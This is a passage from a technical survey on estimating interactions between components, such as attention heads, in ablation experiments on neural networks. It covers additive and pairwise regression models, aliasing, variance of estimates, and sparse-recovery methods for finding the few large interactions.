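INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max ‖H‖.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, which measures how sharply the output curves. H̄ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the two unpatched and two patched runs. The maximum is over the same parallelogram. INT is zero if either difference is zero, or if the output is linear throughout the parallelogram. For six IOI heads with different roles, INT grew roughly in proportion to how far the experimenters moved the head's output towards its corrupted value.

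Similar prompts make both differences small, so INT shrinks faster than the component's own effect. This does not hold for every pair of components. If A and B form a chain that carries the whole difference δ between the outputs on the two prompts, their interaction is −δ, which is equal in size to either main effect however similar the prompts are. The proposition does not have this problem because the component and the rest of the stream are parallel inputs.

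Smoothness also has to hold along the whole path from intact to ablated, not just at the start. Softmax, layer normalization and the GELU units in GPT-2 are all smooth, but many networks use units that switch on abruptly. For example, the hidden unit behind the spurious interaction in Grant and colleagues' small network is off at the start, so its derivatives there are all zero and don't reveal the interaction. The derivatives of a smooth unit with a sharp bend would reveal almost as little.

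Erramilli shows that, apart from sampling error, the error of an additive prediction made from gradients is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of the total change in activations. If twenty components each change the activations by the same amount, this bound is 20 times its value for one component when the changes are at right angles to each other, and 400 times when they are all in the same direction. An additive model therefore has the weakest guarantee when the components ablated together change the activations in similar directions.

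### Polynomials of low degree

If the damage is a polynomial in the gates and no term multiplies more than d different gates, every interaction above order d is exactly zero. For instance, a model whose only nonlinear step multiplies the outputs of two heads has pair interactions but none of higher order.

This guarantee doesn't help much with transformers because they multiply activations too many times. An attention head multiplies queries by keys to get attention scores, then uses the scores to weight the values. Queries, keys and values are each degree-one functions of the residual stream, so even without softmax and normalization, the head's output would be a cubic polynomial in the stream. After a second layer the degree could reach nine, and after GPT-2 small's 12 layers it could reach 531,441, so the guarantee would not exclude any interaction among the model's 144 heads. With softmax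 and normalization, the output is not a polynomial.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a limit on the order of interactions as one of three conditions for proving that a network has few sizeable interactions between parts of its input. In the paper's experiments on language models, the inputs have ten words and the limit is nine, so the condition rules out only one interaction, the one among all ten words. The proof therefore relies mostly on the other two conditions. On average, the network must become more confident as fewer words are masked, and its confidence must not fall too steeply as more are masked.

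### Stability under random changes

Refitting can succeed even if no interaction is zero, as long as the Fourier weight (the sum of squared Fourier coefficients) above order k is small. In 1993 Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan proved this for shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, unless the circuits are extremely large. Almost all of the weight lies below an order that grows as a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size, with a higher power for deeper circuits. But the theorem is of little use for a few hundred components. With 144 components, the base-2 logarithm is about 7, and its cube is already far above 144, the highest possible order.

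Noise stability lets a researcher estimate the weight from measurements. Draw a random mask, then make a second one by keeping each component's state with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. The average product of the two outputs is

h(ρ) = Σ B_j ρ^j, summed over every order j,

where B_j is the Fourier weight at order j. High orders fade fastest because redrawing any one member is enough to scramble a term. If the output barely changes between the two masks, most of its weight must be at low orders.

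Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, applied this to data attribution, which asks how training examples affect a model's predictions. Each "ablation" there means training a network without a random part of its data. They extend the Fourier terms to any mask density and show that an additive fit leaves an error equal to the weight at order two and above. As a share of the total weight, this is at most

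[1 − h(ρ)/h(1)] / (1 − ρ²).

The bound is loose. A perfectly additive output that averages zero has h(ρ)/h(1) = ρ, so the formula gives an upper limit of 1/(1 + ρ) on the interactions' share of the weight. This limit is at least one half, even though the true share is zero. Saunshi and colleagues therefore also fit a polynomial to h at several values of ρ to estimate the weights at orders zero and one. The number of networks they need to train depends on the desired precision but not on the number of training examples.

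By that estimate, interactions made up less than a tenth of the total weight for almost half of 1,000 test examples. But the total includes the square of the average output, which can make an additive model look better than it is. If the right answer leads by 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, interactions could cause all of the variation and still make up only 1/26 of the weight. This may partly explain why the estimated fit was best for examples where the networks were confidently right or wrong.

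The error on a particular set can also be large even when the average error is small. At mask density p, only a fraction p^m of masks remove all m members of a set, so the mean squared error on those masks can be as much as 1/p^m times the overall figure. Saunshi and colleagues use a threshold function to show that this exponential growth can occur. For example, suppose a model answers correctly exactly when more than half of its 21 heads work. At a density of 0.1, ablating one more head changes the answer about six times in a million, so the average effects of 11 heads sum to only 0.00007, even though ablating those 11 heads together always makes the answer wrong.

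Choosing a different scale can remove this failure. If the probability of a correct answer is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the number of working heads, its log-odds are linear in that number, so the heads do not interact on the log-odds scale. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this is why additive models of training data work well when they predict a log-odds margin.

### Sparse masks

The experimenter can also keep interactions rare by ablating few components at a time. An interaction of order k affects a run only if the mask includes all of its members, which has probability p^k. The average size of deletion's error is therefore at most

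Σ p^|T| |I(T)|, summed over every set T with more than k members.

In the example with 20 components, main effects contribute 2.0p on average and pairwise interactions contribute 1.9p², where p is the density. At a density of 0.5, these contributions are 1.0 and 0.475, so the pairwise interactions are hard to ignore. At a density of 0.1, they are 0.2 and 0.019, so the pairwise interactions contribute less than a tenth as much as the main effects.

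A density low enough to leave out higher-order interactions among 20 components may be too high for 144. At a density of 0.1, a mask over GPT-2 small's 144 heads removes about 14 of them and includes on average 103 pairs and 487 triples. At 0.01, it removes one or two heads and includes on average about one pair and half a triple. The number of components removed is therefore a better guide than the density to whether these interactions can be left out.

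However, sparse masks reveal little about components with backups. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models (2025)* studies models that answer questions about images, where ablating any single head barely changed the output on most samples. The study instead scored heads by ablating many at once, comparing ratios from 12.5% to 87.5% and using 75% in the main experiments. When more than half of the heads were ablated, the scores identified smaller sets of heads that accounted for the model's behaviour equally well. But these scores describe a badly damaged model, as do Banzhaf scores for a large group of heads.

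### Evidence that interactions are few and simple

Most of the evidence comes from masking parts of the input. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied these interactions in many networks, calling the Möbius coefficients Harsanyi interactions. Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences, chose ten words in each, and tested all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked words in three language models. On average, only 29 to 51 interactions per sentence were larger than 5% of the largest one, and high-order interactions were usually close to zero.

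The theory assumes that average confidence rises steadily with the number of visible words, which was true for 85% to 90% of sentences. The other sentences also had few large interactions (43 to 80 on average). Nearly a thousand terms fall below the 5% threshold, and if they all had the same sign and were just under it, they would sum to almost 50 times the largest interaction. A count of large terms should therefore be accompanied by a check of how well those terms alone predict the output.

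Ren and colleagues also list cases where the interactions are not sparse, such as a network that judges whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, or an OR relation among many inputs, which expands into many Harsanyi terms. Random noise has a similar effect, because an interaction of order k combines 2^k measurements. If each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a tenth-order interaction has an error of 32σ. A researcher who cannot distinguish such terms from noise may have to leave them out.

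More recent work from the same group handles OR relations by splitting the output into an AND part and an OR part. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 to 150 interactions per prompt with this method. Interactions that two models share tend to involve fewer words than those found in only one model, whose positive and negative effects largely cancel. Some of the sparsity comes from the method, which chooses the split to make the interactions sparse. The cancellation applies to the complete prompt, and once some words are masked, a positive term may disappear while the negative term that offset it remains.

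Butler and colleagues found another regularity, which they call hierarchy. If a set has one of the largest Fourier coefficients, the smaller sets made by removing one member usually do too. This held more than 80% of the time on average for both movie reviews and captioned images, with 20 samples of each. About 200 coefficients predicted the output as well as a much longer list did, even though the reviews had 256 to 512 words. Search algorithms can use hierarchy to avoid checking every possible set.

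Hierarchy among Fourier coefficients does not guarantee hierarchy among Möbius coefficients. For example, ten perfect backups have hierarchical Fourier coefficients, because the coefficients are all the same size. But their only Möbius term, measured from the intact model, has order ten, so an experimenter who looked for interactions only among components with visible main effects would miss this interaction.

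### From words to components

Results for words may not carry over to heads and layers. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, because a well-trained network should handle partly hidden inputs smoothly. Ordinary training gives no comparable reason to expect this when heads are missing. They also assume that confidence, averaged over all sets of a given size, rises as less is masked, which seems less natural for components. On 860 of the 1,000 IOI prompt pairs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, removing all 144 heads did less damage than removing just the 26 in the circuit. This does not contradict an assumption about averages, but it shows how far particular sets can depart from it.

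There is less direct evidence on components, and it is mixed. Erramilli found that an additive model was enough to predict how a set of interventions changed refusals in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The additive model had an R² of 0.983 on held-out interventions, and adding pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement. However, the same procedure did need an interaction term for the IOI heads.

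Butler and colleagues zero-ablated attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time, and measured accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. The table shows how much of their fitted model's Fourier weight is on single heads and how much is on interactions.

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
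| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

In the last three layers, dropping the interactions would remove about half of the fitted weight. Most of that half is on interactions between heads in the same layer, which cannot feed into each other, so direct chains between heads do not explain it. Some of it may come from the choice of measure, since measuring accuracy can create interactions that would not appear in a logit difference. These shares also exclude anything the fitted model did not capture, so they cannot establish how much of the true response is high-order.

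## How are main effects and interactions estimated from a limited number of ablations?

The most direct way to estimate an interaction is to measure every effect in its formula. That takes four measurements for a pair and 2^k for an interaction of order k. Pairs share some of these measurements, so the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small take 10,441 runs: one of the intact model, 144 single ablations and 10,296 double ablations.

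Every measurement has some sampling error, because it averages over a limited number of prompts. In terms of outputs, the pair interaction is

I(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(AB) − Y(none).

If the errors in the four outputs are independent and each has variance σ², the estimated pairwise interaction has variance 4σ², because the variances of independent errors add whether the outputs are added or subtracted. For an interaction of order k, the variance is 2^k σ². Estimating a third-order interaction as precisely as a single output therefore takes eight times as many prompts in each of eight runs, or 64 times the computation.

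### Using the same prompts in every run

The errors are not independent if all four runs use the same prompts. A prompt on which the model does unusually well tends to raise all four outputs, and this shared increase cancels because two outputs have plus signs and two have minus signs. If every pair of outputs has the same correlation r, the variance falls from 4σ² to 4σ²(1 − r), a 20-fold reduction when r is 0.95.

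Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated the interaction between backup head 10.10 and the Name Movers to within ±0.016 from 1,000 pairs of prompts. If the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, using different prompts in each of the four runs would have widened the interval to about ±0.25.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves exactly when sharing random draws across the four runs (ablating none, A, B, and AB) reduces the variance of the interaction estimate. The four covariances between runs that differ by one component must add up to more than the two covariances between runs that differ by both (none with AB, and A with B). The theorem covers any shared random draws, including replacement values and the state of the other components. All 45 pairs of the ten IOI heads met the condition, and sharing reduced the variance by a median factor of 886.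 That factor is inflated because the runs without sharing also differed in which of the other eight heads were ablated, and an experimenter making a direct comparison would keep those heads the same in all four runs.

The condition can fail when the interaction varies a lot. In a test on three-way XOR, sharing prompts raised the variance by about 16%. As a simpler example, suppose the intact output is z, which is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest. Removing either head reverses the output to −z, and removing both restores it to z. The interaction on each prompt is then −4z, which has a variance of 16, whereas using four separate samples of prompts would give a variance of 4. However, only shared prompts would show that the interaction is large on every prompt but averages to zero.

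### Random masks

Direct comparisons use most runs for a single pair. If each mask instead removes about half the components, every run helps estimate the effects of all of them. With seven components and eight runs, an experimenter could run the intact model once and ablate each component once, which estimates seven main effects, each with variance 2σ². Eight suitably balanced masks would instead remove each component in four runs and keep it in the other four. Each main effect is then the difference between two four-run averages, with variance σ²/2. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) gives this kind of efficiency as the advantage of factorial designs.

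However, the effect is now an average over damaged models, and eight runs are too few to separate it from the interactions. Interactions are also harder to estimate than main effects. With N independent masks of density p, the estimate of an order-k term has variance of about

σ² / (N [p(1 − p)]^k),

if noise is the only error. For a pair, this is 16σ²/N at a density of 0.5, 123σ²/N at 0.1 and about 10,200σ²/N at 0.01. Sparse masks keep the model closer to its intact state, but at a density of 0.1 only one run in 100 removes both members of a given pair.

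### Regression with pair columns

To estimate all the terms together, the experimenter fits the model

Δ = c + Σ βᵢaᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + error

by least squares. As before, aᵢ is 1 if component i is missing and 0 if it is present. Each run is a row of a table and each term is a column, with the products aᵢaⱼ as the columns for pairs. For n components there are n + n(n − 1)/2 columns besides the constant. That makes 2,080 columns for 64 components and 10,440 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

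The fit has a unique answer only if no column is a weighted sum of the others, a condition called full rank. This requires at least as many different masks as there are unknown coefficients, unless the experimenter can assume that most interactions are zero. Columns that are nearly weighted sums of others cause a milder problem called poor conditioning, where small errors in the damage become large errors in the coefficients. If two columns have a correlation of 0.99 and are uncorrelated with the rest, each of their coefficients has about 50 times the variance it would have if the two were uncorrelated.

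The columns must also describe what the code does. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that a natural way to code "zero out this head" sets part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer has mixed its heads together, so it does not isolate a head. A regression on such runs would assign effects to the wrong components, however many masks it used.

Statisticians often code a component's two states as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) shows how this changes the meaning of the coefficients in a two-by-two experiment. With 0/1 coding, the fit gives main effects in the intact model, and the Name Movers' coefficient in Erramilli's table is 0.463. With ±1 coding, it gives factorial averages after rescaling, and the coefficient is 0.991. Replacing each 0/1 code a with a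 − δ gives weight δ to the effect with the other component missing, so the coefficient is 0.569 when δ is 0.1. The interaction is 1.056 under all three codings, and the predictions for each cell are the same.

Coding affects the predictions if the fit includes a penalty on large coefficients, because changing the coding changes the coefficients being penalized. Saunshi and colleagues show that, in an additive fit with unlimited data, a ridge penalty (on squared coefficients) shrinks every effect by the same factor. A lasso penalty (on absolute values) reduces the size of every effect by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

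### Aliasing

Erramilli gives the simplest example of aliasing, in which every mask either removes both A and B or leaves both in place, so a, b and ab are equal in every run. An experimenter who measures 1.869 units of damage when both are missing cannot tell how much comes from A, from B and from their interaction. Repeating the same masks gives a more precise estimate of the total damage but does not help divide it among the three.

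A fractional factorial design saves runs by leaving some effects aliased. For three components, one half of the full table is the four masks that remove an odd number of components (A alone, B alone, C alone, or all three). An additive model has four coefficients, so it fits these four runs of the invented example exactly. The last column gives the model's predictions for all eight masks.

| Components removed | Used in the fit? | Damage | Prediction |
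|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | −0.15 |
| A | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | No | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| A and C | No | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| B and C | No | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | Yes | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The model fits these four runs perfectly but is off by 0.55 for A and B. If each component is coded as +1 when missing and −1 when present, the column for the pair B and C is identical to the column for A in these runs, so the estimated effect of A, 0.35, is actually the sum of the two effects. The other four runs would give 0.65. The average effect of A over all eight runs is 0.5, halfway between the two estimates.

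Larger fractions can limit aliasing to terms the experimenter expects to be small. For five components, a well-chosen half of the 32 masks is just enough to estimate the constant, five main effects and ten pair interactions. Each pair interaction is then aliased with the third-order interaction among the other three components, and no runs are left to check that the third-order interactions are small.

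Random masks that all remove the same number of components, m, also have aliases. The main-effect columns always add up to m, so raising every main effect by the same amount and lowering the constant by m times that amount changes no prediction. If the model has pair columns, those that include A add up to m − 1 times A's main-effect column, so raising all of A's interactions by the same amount and lowering A's main effect by m − 1 times that amount also changes no prediction. Using masks of at least three sizes, one of which can be the intact model, removes both aliases.

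### What an additive model measures when components interact

Suppose the experimenter leaves out the pair columns although some interactions are not zero. With independent masks of density p, component j's state is unrelated to the others' states. Its coefficient therefore tends towards the average damage when j is missing minus the average damage when j is present. As in the average J(T, p) defined earlier, each larger interaction counts in proportion to the chance that its other members are missing too, so the coefficient tends to

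βⱼ = I(j) + Σ p^(|T| − 1) I(T), summed over every larger set T that contains j.

This agrees with a formula that Marichal and Mathonet derive for weighted least squares. The table applies it to some perfect backups and chains.

| Component | Main effect | Coefficient at p = 0.1 | Coefficient at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two backups | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| One of three backups | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
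| One link in a chain of two | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At an ablation density of 0.5, where half the components are removed on average, an additive model gives a backup and a link in a chain the same coefficient, even though removing only the backup does no damage and removing only the link does all of it. Fitting the additive model at two densities distinguishes them, because the backup's coefficient rises with density and the link's falls.

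More data does not remove this bias. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, fit an additive model to runs with many heads ablated and treat interactions as noise. Independent noise would average out, but interactions shift the coefficients, and many small interactions can add up to a large shift. For example, a head with a main effect of 0.1 and an interaction of 0.01 with each of 143 other heads has a coefficient of 0.243 at an ablation density of 0.1. This coefficient may be useful for finding heads that matter when others are also ablated, but it overstates the effect of ablating this head alone.

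Clinical trials that test two treatments at once have the same problem. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes Brittain and Wittes, who warn that if the treatments interact, the trial gives a biased estimate of the effect of either one alone. Yates replied to critics of factorial experiments that no other kind of experiment can assess interactions.

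Once the fit includes pair columns, pair interactions no longer bias the main effects, but omitted third-order interactions bias both the main effects and the pair coefficients. By Marichal and Mathonet's general formula, each third-order interaction adds p times its value to the coefficients of its three pairs and subtracts p² times its value from those of its three components, where p is the ablation density. For three perfect backups at p = 0.5, the fit gives each pair an interaction of 0.5 and each component a main effect of −0.25, so removing one backup seems to improve the output although it has no effect.

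### Reading additive component scores

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced COAR, a large-scale additive method. For each test example, COAR ablates random sets of components, records how far the right answer leads the highest-scoring wrong one, and fits a score for every component. In a ResNet-50 image classifier, the components were 22,720 convolutional filters, and each of 100,000 ablations set 5% of them to zero.

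Shah and colleagues then used COAR to predict the results of new masks of the same size. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of ablating filters one at a time. Single ablations on a fixed image have no sampling error, so noise cannot explain the lower correlation. A single ablation measures a filter's effect when all the other filters are intact, while a COAR score averages that effect over models missing about 1,135 other filters. COAR's higher correlation is therefore evidence that interactions matter in this network, although COAR does not estimate any interactions.

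The scores are useful for predicting what happens when many filters are missing, but less useful for finding out what one filter does in the intact model. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to only about 42% of the variance, and the rest comes from both interactions and errors in the fitted scores. Because every mask had the same size, shifting all the scores equally has the same effect on the predictions as changing the constant, so the runs can't separate the two. Such a shift changes neither the ranking of the filters nor the correlation. But a correlation can be high even when all the predictions are twice as large as they should be, so a researcher who needs to know the actual damage should also check the size of the errors.

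### How large an intervention to use

An experimenter can also move activations only part of the way towards their replacements. Erramilli's measurement lemma describes the error this causes when the aim is to estimate the local effect of each component, meaning the rate at which damage begins to grow as the component changes. Let ε be the size of the intervention and x the list of local effects. For a mask a, the measured damage divided by ε is

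aᵀx + w, with |w| ≤ (L/2) ε E‖Da‖² + τ/ε + ν.

(Erramilli uses the change in output, which has the opposite sign but the same bound.) Here aᵀx is the sum of the local effects of the changed components. The error, w, has three sources:

- Curvature makes the response depart from a straight line. L is the largest curvature, and E‖Da‖² is the average squared distance that the mask would move the activations if ε were 1.
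- Some error in the damage, up to τ, does not cancel between the intact and altered runs, and dividing by ε magnifies it.
- The remaining sampling error, up to ν, does not grow when ε is small.

The curvature error grows with ε and the magnified error shrinks, so the best size is in between, at

ε* = √(2τ / (L E‖Da‖²)).

For example, if L E‖Da‖² is 2 and τ is 0.01, the two errors are at most ε and 0.01/ε. The sum of these bounds is smallest at ε = 0.1, where it is 0.2. An intervention ten times larger or smaller raises the sum to 1.01. Using the same prompts for both runs reduces τ and allows smaller interventions. Denser masks usually move the activations further, which increases the curvature error.

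This best size is for estimating local main effects, not interactions. The damage from a pair's interaction is roughly proportional to ε², so it shrinks much faster than the noise when the intervention is small. If the goal is to measure the effect of complete ablation, curvature is part of that effect rather than an error. The lemma also assumes a smooth output, which excludes accuracy, and Erramilli did not estimate L or τ for a real model. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing an intervention size.

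### Testing on held-out masks

Erramilli's procedure adds interactions only when simpler models fail. The experimenter starts with an additive model, either derived from gradients or fitted to ablations, and tests its predictions on held-out masks at the intended size of intervention. If the errors are too large, the experimenter rescales the predictions, for example by multiplying them all by one fitted number. The experimenter then adds pair columns only if the error that remains after rescaling is larger than the noise and the pairs reduce it repeatedly.

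Rescaling is worth trying first because it needs few runs. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, predictions from gradients had an average held-out R² of 0.818 for large interventions. Multiplying the predictions by one fitted number raised the average to 0.960, and fitting that number with only eight runs still gave 0.948. Erramilli uses the term "calibration dimension" for the number of corrections a model needs. It would be two, for instance, if two groups of heads needed separate multipliers.

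Rescaling main effects cannot recover a missing interaction. If two components back each other up perfectly, each has a main effect of zero, which stays zero under any multiplier. Erramilli confirmed this in an artificial system of 64 components with two planted interactions. Every additive model had a held-out R² below 0.5, with or without rescaling, while a model with columns for pairs of components predicted the results for held-out masks almost perfectly.

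Held-out masks can also reveal aliases if they break the pattern that caused the aliasing. In another test, Erramilli ablated an irrelevant component in exactly the same training masks as a relevant one, so either could explain the damage. Independent masks then ruled out the irrelevant component. A random split of the original masks would not have detected the alias, because the two components would still have been ablated together in both the training and held-out sets.

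Since a small average error can hide a large error on rare masks, the held-out masks must include the cases the researcher cares about. Erramilli therefore included extra masks that removed at least two of the three Name Movers.

Failing to detect an improvement also doesn't show that there is none. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the 95% interval for the improvement from pair columns ran from −3.6% to +5.7%, which does not quite rule out the 5% that Erramilli had set beforehand as worthwhile. Hung, quoted in the review of factorial trials, warns that choosing a model by first testing for interactions can raise the false positive rate above the stated significance level. Using fresh masks and prompts for the final estimates avoids using the same data both to choose the model and to judge its effects.

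### Uncertainty and testing many pairs

An estimated interaction depends on which masks and prompts the experimenter drew. Running more masks on the same prompts reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of masks. A bootstrap can account for both sources by drawing prompts and masks with replacement from those in the study, refitting the model, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the estimates gives an approximate 95% interval. If the study also uses held-out masks, all copies of a mask must stay on the same side of the split, or the model will be tested on masks that were used to fit it.

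Prompts made from a few templates need more care, since testing 1,000 name pairs in one template reveals little about other templates. Erramilli resampled both the names and the templates for the direct IOI comparisons. But four templates can form only 35 different resamples, so the resulting interval is a rough guide to results on new sentences.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives. If none of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small interacted, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 515 of them. Dividing the 5% by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction) limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but an estimated interaction then has to be about 4.6 standard errors from zero, instead of about 2, to count as significant. A less strict alternative is to limit the expected share of false positives among the pairs reported.

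Even without any real interactions, the largest of 10,296 pairwise estimates would typically be about four standard errors from zero. Researchers who select the largest interactions should therefore remeasure them on new data. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* does this for single heads, choosing five on one part of the data and measuring their average effect on the rest. That effect was larger than those of 1,000 random control sets, giving a p-value of 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 draws can give. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold for all 10,296 pairs with this method would take more than 200,000 draws.

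## How can the few large interactions be found among many components?

The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776. If only a few of these pairs interact strongly, an experimenter can search for them with far fewer runs than there are pairs. To do this, the experimenter removes many components at once in each run, then works out which short list of terms could have produced the results.

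### Sparse recovery

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 heads matters, and the heads are numbered from 1 to 1,000 in binary, using ten digits each. The first run ablates every head whose first digit is 1, the second run ablates every head whose second digit is 1, and so on. Damage occurs only in the runs where the important head's digit is 1, so ten runs are enough to identify it. Ablating one head at a time could take almost a thousand runs.

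When several heads matter, their effects overlap in the same runs, so the experimenter has to estimate them together. If only K of N possible terms are nonzero, about C × K log(N/K) well-designed runs can be enough, where C is a constant that depends on the masks and the noise. For 20 nonzero terms among GPT-2 small's 10,440 main effects and pair interactions, K log(N/K) is about 125, before multiplying by C.

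Two common ways to find the terms are the lasso, whose penalty sets small coefficients to zero, and orthogonal matching pursuit. Matching pursuit starts with no terms, adds the one whose column best matches the unexplained damage, refits all the terms chosen so far, and repeats. Testing the fit on held-out masks can show when to stop.

The remaining terms do not have to be exactly zero. Erramilli gives the standard bound on the total error in the estimates,

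error ≤ C₀η + C₁σ/√K,

where η limits the measurement error, σ is the sum of the sizes of all terms outside the K largest, and C₀ and C₁ are constants. Many tiny terms can make σ large. If each of the other 10,420 terms in the GPT-2 example had a size of 0.001, σ/√K would be 2.3, which is larger than most of the interactions that researchers have measured on the IOI task.

The bound also requires that the listed terms account for nearly all of the damage and that the masks distinguish any two short lists of terms. Masks that separate main effects well may still fail once the fit includes pairs, because a pair's effect can be aliased with, and so hard to separate from, the effects of other terms.

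Erramilli tested the additive version on a small transformer with 32 components, each a combination of a layer and a token position. The four largest effects made up 98.4% of the sum of squared effects. Matching pursuit needed 12 masks to reach a held-out R² of 0.935, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.989 with the effects from ablating each component alone. Ridge regression, which does not try to pick out a few important components, needed 32 masks to predict equally well, as many as ablating each component alone would take.

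### Lasso on random head knockouts

Bair and colleagues use sparse recovery to find heads that a language model needs for a particular skill. For school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, they draw 100 masks that each zero-ablate about 2% of the heads, balanced so that every head is ablated about equally often. They measure each ablated model's accuracy on 100 problems, fit one coefficient per head with the lasso, and select the five heads whose ablation is estimated to reduce accuracy the most.

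The usual alternative is a greedy search. It ablates each head alone, keeps ablated the one whose removal does the most damage, tests each remaining head again, and repeats until it has chosen five heads. A faster version ablates each head once and takes the top five. The table shows the damage, in percentage points, from removing the five heads each method chose.

| Skill | Greedy, 5,120 runs | Single ablations, 1,024 runs | Lasso, balanced masks |
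|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 runs) |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200 runs) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200 runs) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100 runs) |

For maths, the lasso used about one-fiftieth as many runs as the greedy search, but that count excludes the runs needed to choose the number of masks and their density. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three values of each, which would take 1,800 runs if every combination used new masks. That is still fewer than the greedy search used, but more than ablating each head once. The maths result was also better than usual, as damage averaged 40.6 over three repetitions.

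The heads that the lasso selects vary. With 100 masks, it found on average half of the two heads that did the most damage when ablated alone, and a third of the top five. With 300 masks, these shares rose to two-thirds and just over half. At a density of 2%, each head is ablated in only about two of 100 runs, and about 100 pairs of heads will by chance be ablated in exactly the same two runs. No method can use those runs to distinguish the two heads in such a pair. The search still succeeds on maths because two heads, 15.13 and 16.21, account for most of the damage.

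*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) found a similar limit in three other models. Quirke chose five heads per task by ablating heads one at a time, then measured all 31 combinations of those five directly. Separately, Quirke ran matching pursuit on random masks, 256 of 32 heads and 1,024 of eight heads. This recovered the leading head for arithmetic in one model and for questions about digits in another, but did not recover all the sets of five.

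Bair and colleagues assume that the effects of the important heads roughly add up, and treat interactions as noise. They support this by showing that the method finds heads whose joint removal does a lot of damage, but it could also find such heads if they interacted. A stricter test would compare the sum of the scores with the damage on new masks. Their swearing results suggest that additivity sometimes fails. Removing head 11.2 alone cut swear words by 81.8%, but removing it together with the next four most damaging heads cut them by only 59.9%. The swearing test has just 12 prompts, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

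Their masks also provide little information about pairs. A mask that removes 20 heads includes 190 pairs, so 100 masks include at most 19,000 of the 523,776 pairs, or less than 4%.

Bair and colleagues compared their lasso method with ProxySPEX, which does estimate interactions (its steps are below). Removing the five heads that ProxySPEX selected after 500 runs lowered maths accuracy by 41.9 points. Removing the lasso's five lowered it by 41.1 points when they were selected after 300 runs, and by 34.1 when selected after 100. The lasso searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only the 96 in layers 14 to 16. The smaller search was easier because those layers contain both of the leading maths heads, but ProxySPEX also had only a tenth of the runs that its developers had used. The comparison suggests that a few heads whose removal greatly lowers accuracy can be found without estimating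 interactions, but it is weak evidence about which method better predicts the effect of removing a given set.

### Group testing for Möbius terms

Kang and colleagues developed the sparse Möbius transform in 2024 to find interactions as well as main effects. It draws on group testing, which began with Robert Dorfman's proposal to screen soldiers for syphilis by testing pooled blood samples. The transform's terms measure the effects of keeping inputs, starting from the fully masked state. Swapping "kept" and "ablated" gives the version used here, which measures the damage from ablating components, starting from the intact model.

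Suppose the only nonzero terms for six components, A to F, are a main effect of 0.3 for A and an interaction of 1 between B and E. The search has four steps.

1. Put A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in another. Ablating neither group, the first, the second and both does damage of 0, 0.3, 0 and 1.3. The interaction between the groups is therefore 1, which is the sum of all terms with members in both groups.
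2. Repeat the four runs while keeping one component intact throughout. Keeping A intact leaves the interaction between the groups at 1, so A is not part of it. Keeping B or E intact reduces it to 0, so both belong to it.
3. Check whether the total contains only one term. If it does, each of these tests either leaves the total unchanged or removes all of it. A partial change shows that several terms are mixed together.
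4. Separate mixed terms by using a different grouping. Once a term is alone in one total, subtract it from the others that contain it, which may leave another term alone. This step is known as peeling.

If step 2 tests each component separately, the number of runs grows as Kn for K terms and n components. If no term has more than t members, the experimenter can keep several components intact at once, and the number of runs grows as Kt log n instead. The savings appear only when n is large. A six-word example with four nonzero terms took 56 of the 64 possible runs, while a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 terms took roughly 100,000 of the 2^1000 possible runs.

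The proofs assume that the nonzero terms are scattered at random, but real interactions may cluster around a few components. The number of nonzero terms also depends on the reference state, and a long chain of components has too many when the intact model is the reference.

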